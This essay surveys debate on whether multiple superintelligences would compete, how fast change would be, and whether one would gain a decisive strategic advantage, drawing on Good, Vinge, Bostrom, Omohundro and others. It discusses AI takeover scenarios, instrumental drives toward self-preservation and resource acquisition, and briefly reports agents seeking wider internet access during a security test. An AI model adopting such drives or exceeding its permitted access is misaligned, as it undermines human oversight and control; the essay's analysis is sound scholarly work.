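# Competition among superintelligent agents, the speed of change, and whether coexistence could be stable

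## What is claimed and where the idea came from

A superintelligence is an agent that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every cognitive field. For some sixty years, mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and economists have argued about what would happen if people built one, and part of that debate concerns what would happen if they built several. In one account, the agents would improve themselves quickly, compete with one another for resources and rank, and change the world faster than people could adapt, so the world would be hard to keep stable. Other writers accept some or all of those premises but expect a single winner, a standoff or a bargain instead.

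### The basic terms

The definition of superintelligence is loose. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes the preliminary wording of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who did most to spread the term, about intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds", and notes that Bostrom himself concedes it is vague. It doesn't specify whether the agent thinks faster than people or thinks better. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used "weak superhumanity" for a humanlike mind running at a much higher speed and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a different quality. He doubted that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. The distinction affects how much we can learn from human history about competition among superintelligent agents. Rivalry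 between very fast humanlike minds might look like familiar politics, only faster, but the analogy is much weaker for strongly superhuman minds.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that makes AI better, so each gain helps produce the next. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, under human direction, though none yet met the definition of a superintelligence.

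An outcome is unipolar if one superintelligence shapes the future, and multipolar if several do and none controls the others. Either outcome could include a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart would all qualify. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

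Bostrom uses "agency" broadly enough that a singleton doesn't need a ruler. One of his examples is a self-enforcing moral code that tells each agent to give better treatment to others who follow it. If enough agents adopt the code and can watch one another well enough to catch and punish breaches, any agent still outside does better by joining, so self-interest spreads the code to everyone. To count as a singleton, the code must also prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole of world society. A narrow rule, such as a ban on attacking first, would probably not do this, even if it kept the peace.

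A world of many superintelligences, none of which controls the others, can still be a singleton if a common code binds them all. Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks it more likely true than not. This is therefore a weaker prediction than that one machine will win. In his account, all singletons share the ability to solve coordination problems on a global scale, for instance to stop an arms race or a wasteful rush to colonise space. He also sees a drawback, which is that a bad singleton would have no neighbours. When a state ruins itself today, its neighbours may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers.

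### Good, Vinge and the Spike

The word "singularity", used in most of the early discussion, goes back to a 1958 remark. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge later pointed out that von Neumann still seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress made by people.

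The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," by which Good meant a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Sandberg ends his quotation just before that proviso. Vinge keeps it, and complains that Good did not pursue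 the most disturbing consequences. Good's argument concerns the first machine and involves no rivalry, and the passage leaves open what position a second machine would be in.

In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge took up the idea of an intelligence explosion and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, from large networks together with their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biology. He based his case for speed on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions in the world, one generation at a time, while people can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would be as far ahead of people as people are of natural selection. He wrote about what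 might happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after greater-than-human intelligence arrived.

Vinge argued that nobody could stop the process because of competition. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He thought that competition would also undo safety rules built into the machines, because a machine with rules strict enough to be safe would be less able than one without them. The competitors in this argument are human governments, companies and perhaps artists. Their rivalry may explain why several superintelligences would come into being at about the same time, but it does not by itself show that the superintelligences would be rivals.

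The Australian writer Damien Broderick brought the idea to general readers in *The Spike* (1997), whose title describes the curve of technical progress over time. In *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001), taken from a later edition, Broderick says that the higher one rises on this curve, the faster it climbs ahead. Taken literally, the image implies an asymptote, a vertical line at a definite date that the curve approaches but never crosses. Vinge, however, agreed with a critic in 1998 that his version of the singularity did not imply that anything became infinite. In his lecture notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he again described a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, not necessarily one where a quantity becomes infinite.

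A simple growth equation from Sandberg's survey makes the difference exact. Let X stand for the stock of knowledge, and let it grow at the rate

dX/dt = g · X^φ

where g is a constant and the exponent φ expresses how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential: X keeps doubling at equal intervals and is finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and X reaches infinity at a finite date. Take φ = 2, with X starting at 1 and growing at first by 5 per cent a year. The first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, the next two and a half, and the curve becomes vertical in year twenty. With φ = 1 and the same start, every doubling takes about fourteen years, for ever.

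No real quantity becomes infinite, and Sandberg reports that some economists reject any φ above 1 for that reason. He thinks this is too hasty, because a model with an asymptote may describe events well until shortly before the critical date, when something it omits begins to matter. Dan Clemmensen, quoted by Broderick, likewise grants that the curve is not a true mathematical singularity but says progress would be so fast as to make "no effective difference". He seems right on this point, since people cannot adapt to a world that changes completely every few weeks, whether or not the curve has an asymptote. The claim worth examining is therefore near-vertical change, meaning change so fast that its curve looks almost vertical on a human time scale. Vinge's caution about infinity does not weaken that claim.

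Doubts about the trend itself would weaken the claim, and Broderick had some. He warned that trends become less reliable the farther one projects them, and he provisionally rated the supposed climb towards superintelligence 5 on a ten-point scale of "bogosity", where 10 is the flat Earth.

### The 1998 exchange

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test anything. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson says he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and for two weeks in September 1998 anyone could join the argument on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

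Bostrom's comment did the most to clarify the question. He observed that writers used "the singularity" for at least three different things, and that Vinge seemed to believe in all of them. These were Verticality, the claim that technical progress becomes extremely fast; Superintelligence, the claim that minds far beyond the human level come into existence; and Unpredictability, the claim that nobody before the event can know what comes after it. Bostrom thought it was a purely verbal question whether there would have been a singularity if the first two claims turned out true and the third false, but one worth settling so that people did not misunderstand one another. Eleven years later Sandberg counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and sorted the main ones into much the same three groups, for which he credited Bostrom.

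The philosopher Max More argued in the same exchange that superintelligence could come without Verticality. A superintelligence that wanted to change the world would need money, experiments, and the cooperation of people, firms and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Hanson argued that easy improvements come first, so the task of becoming smarter may get harder as fast as the agent gets smarter. He noted that computers had made engineers far more capable for decades, yet progress in computer chips had not accelerated.

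Bostrom thought the reverse case, Verticality without superintelligence, was less likely. He imagined people mastering nanotechnology, which would let them build almost anything molecule by molecule, before they had superintelligent machines. Progress would then be very fast by the standards of the 1990s, but human engineers would still face a huge task in designing complex machines, and it would presumably take several years before most things were made with nanotechnology. Vinge agreed, and described Verticality as merely a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

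Bostrom mainly criticized Unpredictability, the claim that we can know nothing about the later world. He thought the claim was very strong, and harmful because anyone who believed it would think no present action had foreseeable results and so would have no reason to try to steer events. He offered some predictions of his own to show that the claim was too strong. A superintelligence would probably spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Its basic values would be those its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, and with advanced technology it could shape the world to fit those values. If there were several independent, competing agents, we could predict some of their behaviour by considering what was economically rational. Bostrom added in passing that he suspected there might not be several.

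Vinge was still drawn to the strong version of Unpredictability, but he thought a milder one was the most credible, in which life among superhuman minds would be different in kind from the past and harder to know. Any discussion of whether superintelligences could coexist must assume a version at least this mild, because if Unpredictability held in full, we could say nothing about their conflicts or treaties.

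In the same exchange, Vinge also described a scenario that combined rivalry and speed. Two states have military programmes to build a superintelligence, each convinced that whoever comes first will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better tools, and as the race comes down to its last hours, both take very large risks. He thought this might be a real extinction event.

### Three claims that can be judged separately

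The account of competing superintelligences combines three claims, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

The claim that the agents would compete depends on what they would want and whether they could all have it. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the 1998 exchange, suggested that superintelligent machines might occupy a niche that people do not use, and so have little incentive to dominate people. Machines could also have little incentive to dominate each other if their aims called for different things. That is harder to argue if they all have a use for the same matter and energy, or if some care about rank, which one agent can gain only when another loses it.

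The claim that change would be near-vertical, or extremely fast, doesn't depend on competition. Change could be that fast with a single superintelligence, or with many agents that shared the same goals and had nothing to fight over. Agents could also compete hard while change was much slower, as firms and states do now.

The conclusion that coexistence would be hard depends on more than competition and speed. Fast-moving rivals might still live in peace if defence took few resources, or if something like Bostrom's self-enforcing code made betrayal unprofitable. Slow-moving rivals have fought wars throughout history, so neither speed nor superintelligence is needed for instability. Coexistence among machines is also a separate question from coexistence between machines and humans. Vinge mentioned a scenario of the roboticist Hans Moravec's in which old-style humans keep the Earth while "hardball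 competition" rules everywhere else. Peace among the machines, on the other hand, might leave no room for people.

Writers who take superintelligence seriously hold four views of how competition among superintelligent agents would turn out. Some expect one agent to prevail because an early lead would grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take complete control of the world. Others expect competition to continue without a final winner and to select for the agents that expand fastest. A third group expects a balance of power, in which the agents deter one another because each can make an attack do the attacker more harm than good. A fourth expects the agents to settle with one another because an enforceable agreement would leave every party better off than a fight.

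## Why self-improving agents might compete for resources and status

The argument for expecting superintelligences to compete is that agents with very different ultimate aims would still want some of the same things along the way. It doesn't require knowing what those aims would be, or assuming that the agents would be greedy, proud or aggressive.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on one island, calculate the digits of pi for ever, or make as many paperclips as possible. If Bostrom is right, we can't conclude that superintelligences would be rivals just because people are, or that they would be peaceful just because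 we associate wisdom with benevolence.

### From almost any goal to the same resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) listed several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He argued that a system that pursues goals has reason to model its own workings and improve them. As it does so, it will tend to make its goals explicit as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number so that the agent can compare its options. Almost all such systems will then protect that function from tampering, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

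Bostrom uses the term "instrumental goals" for goals an agent seeks because they help with almost any final goal. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Nobody has an urge to fill in a tax return, he points out, yet most people do it because trouble over taxes would get in the way of many other things they want. An agent that wants digits of pi can calculate more of them if it still exists next year, if nobody has changed its goal, and if it has more computers and energy. An agent that wants paperclips has much the same instrumental goals.

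Better technology makes agents with different goals more likely to want the same resources. An agent that can turn matter and energy into almost anything can use them for almost any purpose, including running its own mind faster, keeping backups and building defences. In Bostrom's account, even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use resources from beyond it to compute better ways to use the planet and to fortify it. Expansion would also take little effort once somebody could build a spacecraft that copies itself, because a single successful launch would start the process. Discounting the future would not stop the expansion. An agent that does so may care almost nothing today about energy it will collect in a hundred million years, but it cares just as little about the resources it will use to launch another probe then.

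The supply of resources is enormous but finite. Nothing travels faster than light, and the expansion of the universe is speeding up, so distant regions are moving permanently out of reach. The nearby supply, which an agent could use soonest, is far smaller.

A second superintelligence would use energy and matter that the first could have used, and it might be the only thing able to destroy the first or rewrite its goals. Bostrom says something similar about people, who might threaten a superintelligence and "certainly constitute physical resources", but an equal would be a much more serious threat. Self-improvement also gives agents a reason to compete to become the first superintelligence, since only one can be first. Bostrom argues that an agent with fairly unbounded goals would put a very high value on improving its own mind if it were in a position to become the first superintelligence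 and perhaps gain a decisive advantage.

The number of competitors depends on how many different goals there are, and may be much smaller than the number of machines. Software can copy itself, and Bostrom suggests that for some purposes it makes more sense to distinguish such agents by their final values than by their bodies or memories. A million copies of a paperclip maximiser have no reason to fight over which of them makes the paperclips, but copies of an agent that wants its own private reward might have many reasons to fight each other.

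Most of this reasoning, however, concerns an agent without equals. Bostrom argues that a singleton would have reason to acquire resources without limit, then warns that the possible presence of other superintelligences complicates the argument in ways nobody yet fully understands. A latecomer, for instance, might find that others had already secured everything within reach. He gives good reasons to think that many agents would have a use for the same resources, but he doesn't establish that they would try to take them from one another.

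### A formal version

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the verbal argument into a small mathematical model. They divide the universe into n regions, where region i is in some state sᵢ, and they give the agent a utility that is simply a sum over regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

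The agent has a pool of resources, and a larger pool makes more actions available. It chooses the plan that leads to the final state with the highest utility.

Now suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in region i, so Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there. Let u be the best result the agent can get in the other regions without additional resources. If it can extract resources from region i, getting back at least the resources it uses to do so, and those resources would let it do better than u elsewhere, then every optimal plan extracts them. Even if the agent cares slightly about the region, so that what happens there can change its utility by at most Δu, it still extracts the resources whenever they would let it get more than u + Δu elsewhere.

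The paper illustrates this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of, say, 100 bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy or spend one unit to flip a bit, and it wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one, which it doesn't care about. If the regions it cares about start with at least 100 zeros between them, the agent burns at least 99 of the 100 bits in the region it doesn't care about. In the other regions, it sets what it can to 1 and burns nearly everything else.

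If we place a second agent in the neglected region, the first has an incentive to strip the second's home of resources, and the second may have the same incentive towards the first's home. This extrapolates from the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who say it can handle other agents only if the first agent can already predict the results of its actions among them. They leave the case of similarly powerful competitors to future work. They also assume a perfect maximiser, which no real system could be.

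In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades and cooperates as long as doing so brings it more than it could get by force or other means. Earlier writers had argued that trade and cooperation are themselves instrumental goals, so intelligent machines would have to become ethical. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this holds only while the machine is not much more powerful than the people it deals with. A superintelligence would not meet that condition when dealing with people, but two superintelligences of similar strength might well meet it with each other. The same reasoning therefore predicts less conflict between such machines than between machines and humans.

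### Competition without a fight

Two agents can want the same resources and still have good reason not to fight over them. Suppose that A and B face a stock of size 1. A fight would destroy 20 per cent of it, A would win with probability 0.7, and the winner would take whatever was left. If both value resources linearly, so that twice as much is worth exactly twice as much, the fight is worth

- to A: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
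- to B: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

A fights unless B offers it at least 0.56, and B accepts anything above 0.24. Any split that gives A more than 0.56 and less than 0.76 is better for both than fighting. That range is 0.20 wide, the same amount the fight would destroy. More destructive weapons would widen it, and it would nearly disappear if victory destroyed almost nothing.

Attitudes to risk can matter as much as strength. Suppose A's utility is the square root of its share, so each extra unit is worth less to it than the last. Fighting now gives A an expected utility of 0.7 × √0.8, or about 0.63, the same utility as a guaranteed share of about 0.39 would. So A would settle for well under half, even though it is the stronger agent. If B had the same attitude to risk, it would settle for about 0.07, and both would prefer any split that gave A between 0.39 and 0.93 to fighting.

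It isn't clear whether a superintelligence would value additional resources linearly or with diminishing returns. A paperclip maximiser values the last paperclip as much as the first, so it demands a lot in any bargain. An agent that cares mostly about its home planet gets most of what it wants from a small share of resources, and should be much easier to bargain with. The instrumental argument for acquiring resources applies to both agents, so it doesn't settle which one a superintelligence would resemble.

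An agent might even prefer to gamble. If each agent's utility is the square of its share, A would accept no less than 0.67 of the stock and B no less than 0.44. These add up to more than 1, so no split satisfies both. Drawing lots for the whole stock, with A's chance set at 0.7, would still be better for both than fighting, because the odds would be the same as in a fight and none of the stock would be destroyed. But the loser would have to hand over everything without a struggle, and there is no guarantee that either side would keep the deal, particularly if one is growing stronger.

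Even if there is a way to divide resources that two agents would both prefer to fighting, they may not find it. Suppose fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources and the winner would take the rest. If each agent believed it would win with probability 0.7, each would demand at least 56% of the resources to keep the peace. Together they would demand 112%, so no division could satisfy both.

### Rank, reputation and habit

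Unlike energy or matter, much of status is a positional good, meaning that its worth depends on having more of it than others do. Suppose that A and B now care only about their lead, which is their own share minus the other's. A fight gives A an expected lead of 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.32 and B one of −0.32. A split that gives A 0.66 produces the same leads, so A refuses anything less and B refuses to concede anything more. Losing a fifth of the stock in a fight no longer gives them a reason to settle, because any gain in one agent's lead is an equal loss in the other's.

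A weaker concern with rank rules out fewer agreements. If each agent subtracts only half of the other's share from its own, they can agree on any split that gives A between about 0.63 and 0.69. That range is a third as wide as when neither agent cares about the other's share. So it matters a good deal whether superintelligences would want rank for its own sake, and how much.

People seem to compete for both resources and status. E-International Relations' *Why Nations Fight* attributes some wars to a universal human drive for self-esteem, which people satisfy by winning honour or standing among their peers. In this account, states have no psyches or emotions, but the people who lead them or identify with them project their own needs onto them and feel better when their side wins. A superintelligence might, like a state, be a powerful agent with no self-esteem of its own to satisfy. Its makers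 could still project their needs onto it, and a government that badly wanted to be first might build a machine with the same preference.

Bostrom argues that an artificial mind need not care about status at all. He would be less surprised to find a concern with reputation in an intelligent alien, because an alien would have evolved, perhaps in a social species. His orthogonality thesis allows for a machine whose final goal is to outrank all others, but we can't infer from this how likely such a machine is. It is therefore a conjecture that superintelligences would want rank for its own sake. Competition for resources doesn't depend on that conjecture. Bostrom notes that people often accumulate wealth for the sake of status, but says that an agent without social concerns might still want more than a modest amount.

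Reputation is easier to defend than status as a motive for machines, because an agent can find a reputation useful without having any feelings about it. Dafoe (2012), in *Resolve, Reputation, and War*, observes that leaders have often been obsessed with how other leaders see them. Historians have argued that many wars were fought for reputation, honour, status and prestige, but Dafoe found little systematic study of this. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) reviewed reputation and status together in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, but the two motives are worth separating when discussing AI. A state may want a reputation for resolve, meaning a willingness to fight over an issue, purely because it expects others to leave it alone as a result.

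Even among states, it is uncertain whether a reputation for resolve deters attack. *The Beholders of Time*, a study of how long wars last, contrasts the economist Thomas Schelling's view that it does with later work in which such a reputation often turns a crisis into a war. The study's hypothesis was that a reputation for aggression would make wars longer, but wars tended to be shorter when the state that started them had one.

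The instrumental argument also applies to a reputation for resolve. Any agent with something to protect is better off if others expect to suffer heavy losses if they attack it. Unlike rank, this reputation isn't strictly zero-sum, since two agents can both be known to hit back and both be safer for it. It becomes dangerous when an agent fights over something trivial to earn it. Superintelligences might also need it less than states do. Bostrom suggests that an agent able to change its own goals could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. Its threats and promises would then be credible without a history of past fights. All of this is inference from the general argument and the behaviour of states, and nobody has observed it in a superintelligence.

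Agents might also come to care about status by accident, through training. Bostrom allows that a machine copied in detail from a human brain might inherit the person's motives, although he warns that copying and later enhancement could easily corrupt them. Today's language models are not copies of brains, but they learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about people who want to win, so one could guess that they pick up some of that desire. Systems rewarded in training for beating others might also come to value winning itself, or they might just learn to play well. Bostrom's argument about inheritance doesn't cover either case, and both guesses need evidence from the behaviour of actual systems.

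### Reasons why the agents might not compete

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, questions whether different goals lead to the same means. He uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were selected at random. He finds some biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. But he has also argued that we should not consider such an agent more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival or its acquisition of resources. A critic objected that none of his models contains an action much like acquiring resources, which is meant to put the agent in a better position later. The objection seems fair, since a model can't show whether an agent would save money if the agent has no future in which to spend it. Gallow's positive findings may also matter more for rivalry than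 they first appear to, because a powerful agent with its own goals leaves a great deal to chance for those around it.

Another reason for doubt is that some goals can be satisfied with limited resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and many less unusual agents might also reach a point where they had enough. Bostrom replies that even an agent with a limited goal can have unlimited uses for resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check the count again and again, as long as it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside.

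That reply is much more convincing when the universe is empty than when the agent would have to fight a rival for resources. Suppose the agent is already 99.9 per cent certain that it has its 32 paperclips. More checking could add at most 0.1 percentage points of certainty, which would not justify a fight with a 30 per cent chance of defeat and the loss of the paperclips. Such an agent might gather resources that nobody else wanted, but it would be unlikely to start a war. It would still have to consider defence if any of its neighbours had open-ended goals, and those neighbours might end up with most of the resources simply because they kept expanding.

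In the 1998 exchange, Nielsen suggested that superintelligent machines might occupy a niche of their own. He remarked that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that very intelligent beings may have neither the wish nor the ability to dominate every part of life. He compared people with bacteria, which mostly don't compete with each other even though either could reasonably be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means. Vinge found this plausible and imagined that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates would be possible. He added that some second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in our part of the universe.

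Agents with different goals could still compete for resources. One might need cold, quiet places for long calculations while another wanted to rearrange planets, but both could use energy and matter, which become more interchangeable as technology improves. The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a richer supply elsewhere isn't enough, because an agent can use both that supply and Earth's. Each square metre of land on Earth receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre holds about ten times that much energy in living matter. Anyone claiming that an agent would leave these resources alone has to show that the agent would lose more than it gained by taking them.

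Some writers doubt that a superintelligence would leave land alone if only people defended it. It is much more plausible that it would leave alone a region held by another superintelligence, because the owner could make the region hard to take. Separate niches could therefore keep the peace between equals without protecting anyone weaker. People, for example, mostly ignore bacteria but kill enormous numbers of them when they get in the way. Whether the niches would stay separate depends on how easily one superintelligence could attack another.

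A more basic doubt is whether the systems would have open-ended goals at all. Benson-Tilsen and Soares limit their conclusion to powerful autonomous agents that maximise a utility function or come close to it, and they suggest that people could avoid building such agents. One alternative, based on an old idea from the economist Herbert Simon, is an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares aren't sure that this would be safe, since one good enough plan is to build a powerful maximiser and let it do the work. Most present AI systems carry out tasks that people give them, and if they have no goals that outlast the task, any rivalry between them is a rivalry between their users. But an agent with a narrow task may still seek resources that are useful beyond it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had only a security test to pass, but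 they worked hard to get better internet access because they thought it might be generally useful, according to one of the outside researchers who investigated them.

Omohundro's argument can't settle this doubt, because it begins with systems that already seek goals. He describes how such a system would change as it improved itself, but leaves open whether a system that merely performs tasks would become one. People may build a goal-seeking system before one develops that way. If an agent with lasting goals of its own is better at running a company or an army than one that stops and waits for instructions, the rivalry Vinge described among governments and firms gives them a reason to build it.

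## The view that one agent would prevail

Some writers think one agent would get so far ahead that the others could never become serious rivals. Bostrom made the fullest case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, arguing that a lead of some months might be enough for the first strong superintelligence to deal with every potential challenger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the lead to emerge even more suddenly.

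The case depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes Bostrom's definition, under which an agent has this advantage if its lead, in technology and otherwise, is large enough for it to "achieve complete world domination". Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, uses a stricter test, which requires the agent to have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. A state that could conquer the world but would lose half its cities to retaliation might meet Bostrom's definition but would fail Takahashi's test.

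### From an early lead to lasting control

The argument starts with the first project whose AI can do most of the work of improving itself. If each improvement speeds up the next, that project may go from slightly ahead to far ahead before anyone else reaches the same point. Yudkowsky compares this to the atomic bomb, because a country either has a working bomb or doesn't, and there is no slightly worse bomb beforehand that would have alerted its neighbours. He also points to evolution, which produced slightly brainier animals for hundreds of millions of years and then, quite suddenly, people. If superintelligence arrived like that, a project only months behind might be unable to resist the leader.

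Critics doubt that a lead would grow this much or last long enough. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that AIs only slightly less intelligent than the leader might be able to resist it. Even an agent able to break into a rival's system would need time to take full control of it.

If the leader gets far enough ahead, it has a strong motive to stop dangerous rivals before they mature, when doing so is easiest. In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman asks why strong people don't already take everything from weak ones. He answers that conquest takes a lot of effort, and that the most valuable resource is often the other person, who produces much less when enslaved. These reasons may not apply to an AI. It might be so much stronger than each rival that conquest would take little effort, and it could copy itself onto captured computers and use them as well as their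 previous owner did.

One agent could prevail without a war. Suppose A has a 99 per cent chance of winning a fight against B, and the fight would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources at stake. If both value resources linearly, A will refuse any offer below 98 per cent, and B will accept anything above 1 per cent. B might therefore surrender nearly everything without fighting.

The last step is that the winner stays in control. This is partly true by definition, since Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. The substantive claim is that an agent with a decisive advantage could make itself that secure. Hoffman thinks it could, because it would have the incentive and the ability to suppress any other agent of similar power.

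Distance is one difficulty for this view. Takahashi notes that the speed of light limits how fast an agent can respond when its parts are far apart. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, so an agent that spread beyond the solar system would have to let its distant copies act alone. They would remain parts of one agent only if their goals stayed the same. A superintelligence would have good reason to keep those goals the same, but nobody knows how reliably it could do so over very long periods.

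### The American monopoly after 1945

Governments have held large leads without taking over the world. Bostrom's main comparison is with the United States, which was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. *Superintelligent takeover*, Ben Walker's Dialogue Review article retelling Bostrom's chapter, describes two ways the United States might have used its monopoly to create a singleton.

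The United States could have built up its arsenal and then threatened the Soviet Union with a first strike, or carried one out. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, at times supported this, and so did von Neumann. Or the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to bargain for a world authority over nuclear weapons. The Baruch plan of 1946 would have gone partway, putting nuclear weapons under an international agency and requiring the permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their veto on nuclear matters. The plan collapsed because Stalin saw that the United States and its allies could easily outvote him.

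Bostrom argues that many of the things that held the United States back, such as aversion to risk, would not hold back an AI. People are reluctant to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states rarely risk all their territory to gain another tenth. An AI might not be averse to such risks.

Suppose an agent has a share s of everything at stake and can gamble that share for the whole. If it values resources linearly, it gains on average whenever its chance of winning is above s. If its utility is the square root of its share, its chance has to be above √s. If each held a quarter of the world, an AI with linear utility would gamble at a 26 per cent chance of winning, while a more cautious government with square-root utility would need more than 50 per cent. But if the prize were most of the reachable universe and each held only a millionth of it, the AI would need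 a chance of just over one in a million and the government just over one in a thousand. Ordinary caution would therefore do little to restrain an agent with ambitions on that scale.

These figures assume that an agent that declines to gamble keeps only what it has. If a linear AI could instead expect a third of the universe from a peaceful division, it would gamble only if its chance of winning were better than one in three.

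Internal division is another restraint. Walker imagines a movement with 60 per cent support, enough to disenfranchise the other 40 per cent. A faction within the majority might dislike how the campaign was going and turn on its leaders. An AI that is one coherent entity doesn't face this risk. That seems plausible for a single program, or for many copies with one shared goal, but less so for an AI that takes orders from a government, because ministers, generals and engineers would still have to agree on the orders.

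Walker's example, a first strike on 20 Soviet cities, would also have killed enormous numbers of people and might have lacked public support. A superintelligence, by contrast, might be able to disarm every other country without killing anyone or damaging anything.

Governments may also hold back because they don't know how strong they are. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant doubted that the United States could have won. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and Stalin might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. A superintelligence could inspect its own workings and simulate a campaign many times, so it might know its own strength much better. It would still need to know its opponents' strength, which is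 much harder to judge if one of them is another superintelligence that could hide what it can do.

If the doubts about an American victory are right, the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage, and its restraint isn't evidence of what a government with one would do. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* considers it implausible that several groups would hold such an advantage at different times and none would use it to entrench its influence.

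### One winner after a period of many

Several superintelligences might arrive at about the same time, with none far enough ahead to control the others. Bostrom argues in a later chapter of *Superintelligence* that one of them could still prevail if a second technological transition gave it a decisive advantage. For example, the first superintelligences might be sped-up copies of human brains, roughly equal in strength. If one of them then worked out how to design a far better mind from scratch, it would be as far ahead of the others as a lone front-runner would have been at the start.

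One agent might also prevail by luck. Takahashi describes a "frozen accident", in which an agent gets a temporary lead by chance and makes it permanent before the others catch up.

If Hoffman is right that a multipolar world can turn into a singleton but a singleton never turns back, even a small yearly chance of that change becomes large over time. At 1 per cent a year, a multipolar world has a 37 per cent chance of lasting one century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. So one agent could eventually prevail even if several coexist for the first few decades.

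The result depends on the yearly risk staying high. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by 2 per cent of its value each year, a multipolar world has about a 61 per cent chance of lasting for ever. The risk might fall if fewer large discoveries remained, or if the agents became better at watching one another.

### One set of values and a reason to race

Millidge (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that if one agent will decide the future, people must get alignment perfectly right on the first attempt. Alignment is the match between what an AI pursues and what people want it to pursue. Steven Adler makes a similar point in a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comparing the problem to spaceflight. A failed landing sets engineers back a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars, but they can try again. According to the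 book, a failure to control superintelligence could kill everyone. If there were several superintelligences, some might care about people and be strong enough to protect them, but if only one prevails, the chance of a good outcome is roughly the chance that it has good values.

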